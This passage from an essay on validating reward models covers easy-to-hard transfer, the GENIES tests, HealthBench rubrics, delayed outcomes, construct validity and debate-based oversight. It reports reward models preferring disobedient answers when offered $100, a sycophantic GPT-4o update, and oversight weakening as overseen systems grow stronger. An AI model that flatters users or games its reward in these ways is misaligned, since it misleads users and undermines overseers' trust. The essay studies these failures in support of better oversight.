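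They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and took a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With 1,024 samples per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters solved 52.5% of the test set. An unweighted vote over 256 samples, from generators that had also trained only on easy problems, solved at most 46.0%. The extra samples may explain some of the difference, and nearly half of the test problems should come from the easy levels. But the reward models also improved results on the hard problems alone, so some of what they learned from easy solutions carried over to hard ones.

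Sun and colleagues also used such a reward model for reinforcement learning. Training with human supervision only on easy problems worked better than imitating solutions or rewarding correct final answers on problems of every difficulty. They think evaluators transfer well to harder problems because checking a solution is easier than producing one. A hard mathematics problem may also need much the same kinds of steps as an easy one, only more of them. Deciding whether to train as a nurse takes more than extra steps of the kind used to answer an easy career question.

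Research on models that solve problems, rather than judge answers, has found less transfer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found limited transfer both from easy to hard problems and from hard to easy. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that training on hard problems helps with easy ones, but not the reverse. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most training methods gave gains on harder instances of a familiar task. The gains were close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, which suggests that changing a problem's form can matter more than increasing its difficulty.

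To test transfer directly, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, assembled 69 pairs of datasets, trained reward models on one dataset in each pair and tested them on the other. Some of the models appeared to transfer well. A reward model built on LLaMA-30B and trained only on Python programming picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. Training on easy visual puzzles gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

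They then built tests in which the answer that followed the instruction differed from the one that sounded like ordinary text. One simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though using capitals would earn it $100. Reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and some answers that repeated common human misconceptions.

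Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model's choices with a rule that picks whichever answer is more predictable to the original language model. Across the test datasets, the LLaMA-30B reward model agreed with that rule 70% of the time and with the correct labels 66% of the time. Good answers to ordinary questions also tend to be predictable, so the reward model's success on history questions is weak evidence that it had learned to judge whether an answer follows instructions.

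Clymer and colleagues compared several training methods on the 15 hardest pairs. Standard fine-tuning was 94% accurate on familiar data, compared with 86% for a method that reads a direction in the model's internal state. The second method generalised better, but a developer who chose between them by accuracy on familiar data would have picked the other one instead. Even the second method scored close to chance or below it on six of the 15 pairs.

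### Expert rubrics

For some goals, experts can list what a good answer should contain even though they can't name the best one. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations, with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

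A hypothetical rubric for the paracetamol question gives 10 points for a dose within the limit, 6 for asking about the strength of the syrup, and 4 for saying how long to wait before the next dose. It deducts 10 points for a dose above the limit. An answer that gave only the right dose would score 10 out of 20, or 50%. An answer that gave double the right dose but met the other two criteria would score zero.

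OpenAI also compared the language model's decisions with physicians' decisions on some of the criteria, and found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the model to apply the rubric, but doesn't show that the rubric captures good medical advice, because a consideration that all the physicians overlooked would be missing from every score.

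Rubrics probably work better for medicine than for life decisions because doctors largely agree on what counts as a good outcome. A rubric for the would-be nurse could reward asking about savings and explaining how to leave the course early. An answer could meet every such criterion and still steer the person towards the wrong choice. Experts who value security would write different criteria from experts who value meaningful work. Agreement within either group wouldn't settle which criteria to use.

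### Outcomes that arrive later

Measuring later outcomes avoids some of these problems. A developer could randomly assign people who ask about a career change to one of two policies and contact them a year later. The two groups would be alike on average, so a difference between their outcomes could be attributed to the policies, even though nobody would know how any one person would have fared with the other policy's advice.

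Such a trial has to be large. Suppose better advice raises the share of people who are content with their decision from 50% to 55%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 1,560 people in each group. If half don't reply, the developer needs to enroll over 3,100 in each, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't. The policies being compared are also a year old by the time the result arrives.

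To avoid waiting years for outcomes, researchers could take decisions from ten years ago, hide what happened, and test whether a reward model scores the advice that turned out better for people in similar circumstances higher. They would have to make sure the outcomes weren't in the model's training data, and account for the possibility that people who took cautious advice already differed from people who took bold advice.

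A measured outcome can still miss the goal. Contentment after a year is close to reported life satisfaction, which Christiano contrasts with living a good life. People may report being content because they have grown used to a poor decision. Income, health and whether someone finished the course each cover another part of the goal but have their own faults.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have faced the same difficulty for much longer, since nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl used the term "construct" for an attribute that people are assumed to have and that a test is assumed to reflect. They argued that when no single criterion defines the attribute, researchers should work out what it ought to be related to and check whether test scores show those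 relationships. For example, an anxiety score should rise before an examination and fall after effective treatment.

The two most important checks on a reward are whether it agrees with independent measures of the same goal, which psychologists call convergence, and whether it stays the same when something irrelevant to the goal changes. The LLaMA reward model did well on new subjects, which looked like convergence, but an offer of $100 could change its output.

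With three measures, convergence can even give an estimate of how closely the reward follows a goal that nobody observes. Suppose a developer has the reward's scores, ratings from an expert panel, and users' ratings a year later for the same set of answers. Suppose also that each measure reflects the goal plus errors that are independent of the errors in the other two. The correlation between any two measures is then the product of their correlations with the goal, which gives

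$$(\text{reward with goal})^2 = \frac{(\text{reward with experts}) \times (\text{reward with later ratings})}{\text{experts with later ratings}}$$

If the three observed correlations are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.64, so the reward's correlation with the goal is the square root of that, 0.8. The observed correlations are lower because the experts and the later ratings are poor measures of the goal.

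The result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the reward model and the experts both overrate confident answers, and this raises the correlation between them from 0.48 to 0.60. The formula then gives 0.89, so the shared bias makes the reward look better. A fourth measure would allow a partial check, because all combinations of three measures should give roughly the same answer if the errors are independent.

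Measures are more likely to have independent errors when different people make them at different times, using different methods. OpenAI's user trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update was a weaker check because the reward also included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Two language models from one company would also be a poor pair of measures, since they would probably share errors.

For the career question, a developer could combine an expert panel, planted factual errors and a follow-up after a year. To check for irrelevant influences, the developer would vary the answer's confidence, length and agreement with what the user already wanted. Passing these tests would not prove that the reward captures the goal, but flattery alone would be unlikely to explain the result, because rewarding flattery would not lower the score of an answer with a wrong tuition fee.

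### When checkable cases are different

All this evidence comes from cases that people can check, and those cases may differ systematically from the rest. People can check an answer when feedback comes quickly, when experts share a standard, or when the task splits into small parts. A reward model could learn rules that work only under those conditions. More checkable examples would then raise confidence in the reward without making it more accurate on the cases nobody can check.

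*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most positive results for debate come from experiments that deny the judge access to reference material. In those experiments, a debater can win by quoting the right passage. A judge who has all the material but can't follow the reasoning faces a different problem. Sandwiching has a similar limit because its non-experts lack knowledge that other people have, whereas on tasks beyond the best experts, nobody can supply the answer.

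One reply is to break the uncheckable judgement into smaller ones that a person can check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the idea behind debate as each side focusing on a flaw in part of the other's argument, then on a part of that part, until a person can judge what remains. If this works, the reward doesn't have to extend to an entirely new kind of case. Debate would suit claims about tuition fees or nurses' pay, but not the question of whether the person is willing to give up three years of income for the work, because no smaller factual question settles it. A debate may also become too long for the judge to follow.

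Researchers can also look at how performance changes as cases become harder to check. They have more reason to expect reasonable accuracy on slightly harder cases if a reward is 90% accurate on easy cases, 88% on medium ones and 86% on hard ones than if the figures are 90%, 80% and 60%. But Elasky and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) on four oversight games, in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger relative to its overseer. A trend can also stop holding when the kind of problem changes, as it did for models given a familiar procedure in a new representation.

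Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to wind tunnels, which don't reproduce a real flight but do expose weak aircraft parts. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. A reward model that prefers a disobedient answer because the prompt mentions $100 is judging something other than obedience, so there is little reason to trust it where nobody can check. Clymer and colleagues also found that how well a smaller model generalised on each pair of datasets strongly predicted how well a larger one did, with a correlation of 0.95 between models of 13 and 30 billion parameters. Developers may therefore be able to find some failures early and with less compute by testing smaller models. But people could judge every task in the collection, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that methods that work there may not carry over to tasks beyond human ability.

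A developer can also make a smaller claim, that the reward tracks qualities people can check now. For the would-be nurse, tests could provide evidence that the reward favors answers that give correct fees and salaries, ask about savings and dependants, state what is uncertain, and don't simply agree with the user. The user would still make the decision. A policy trained on that reward might give better advice than one trained on thumbs ratings, but showing this would require comparing what later happened to the people each one advised.
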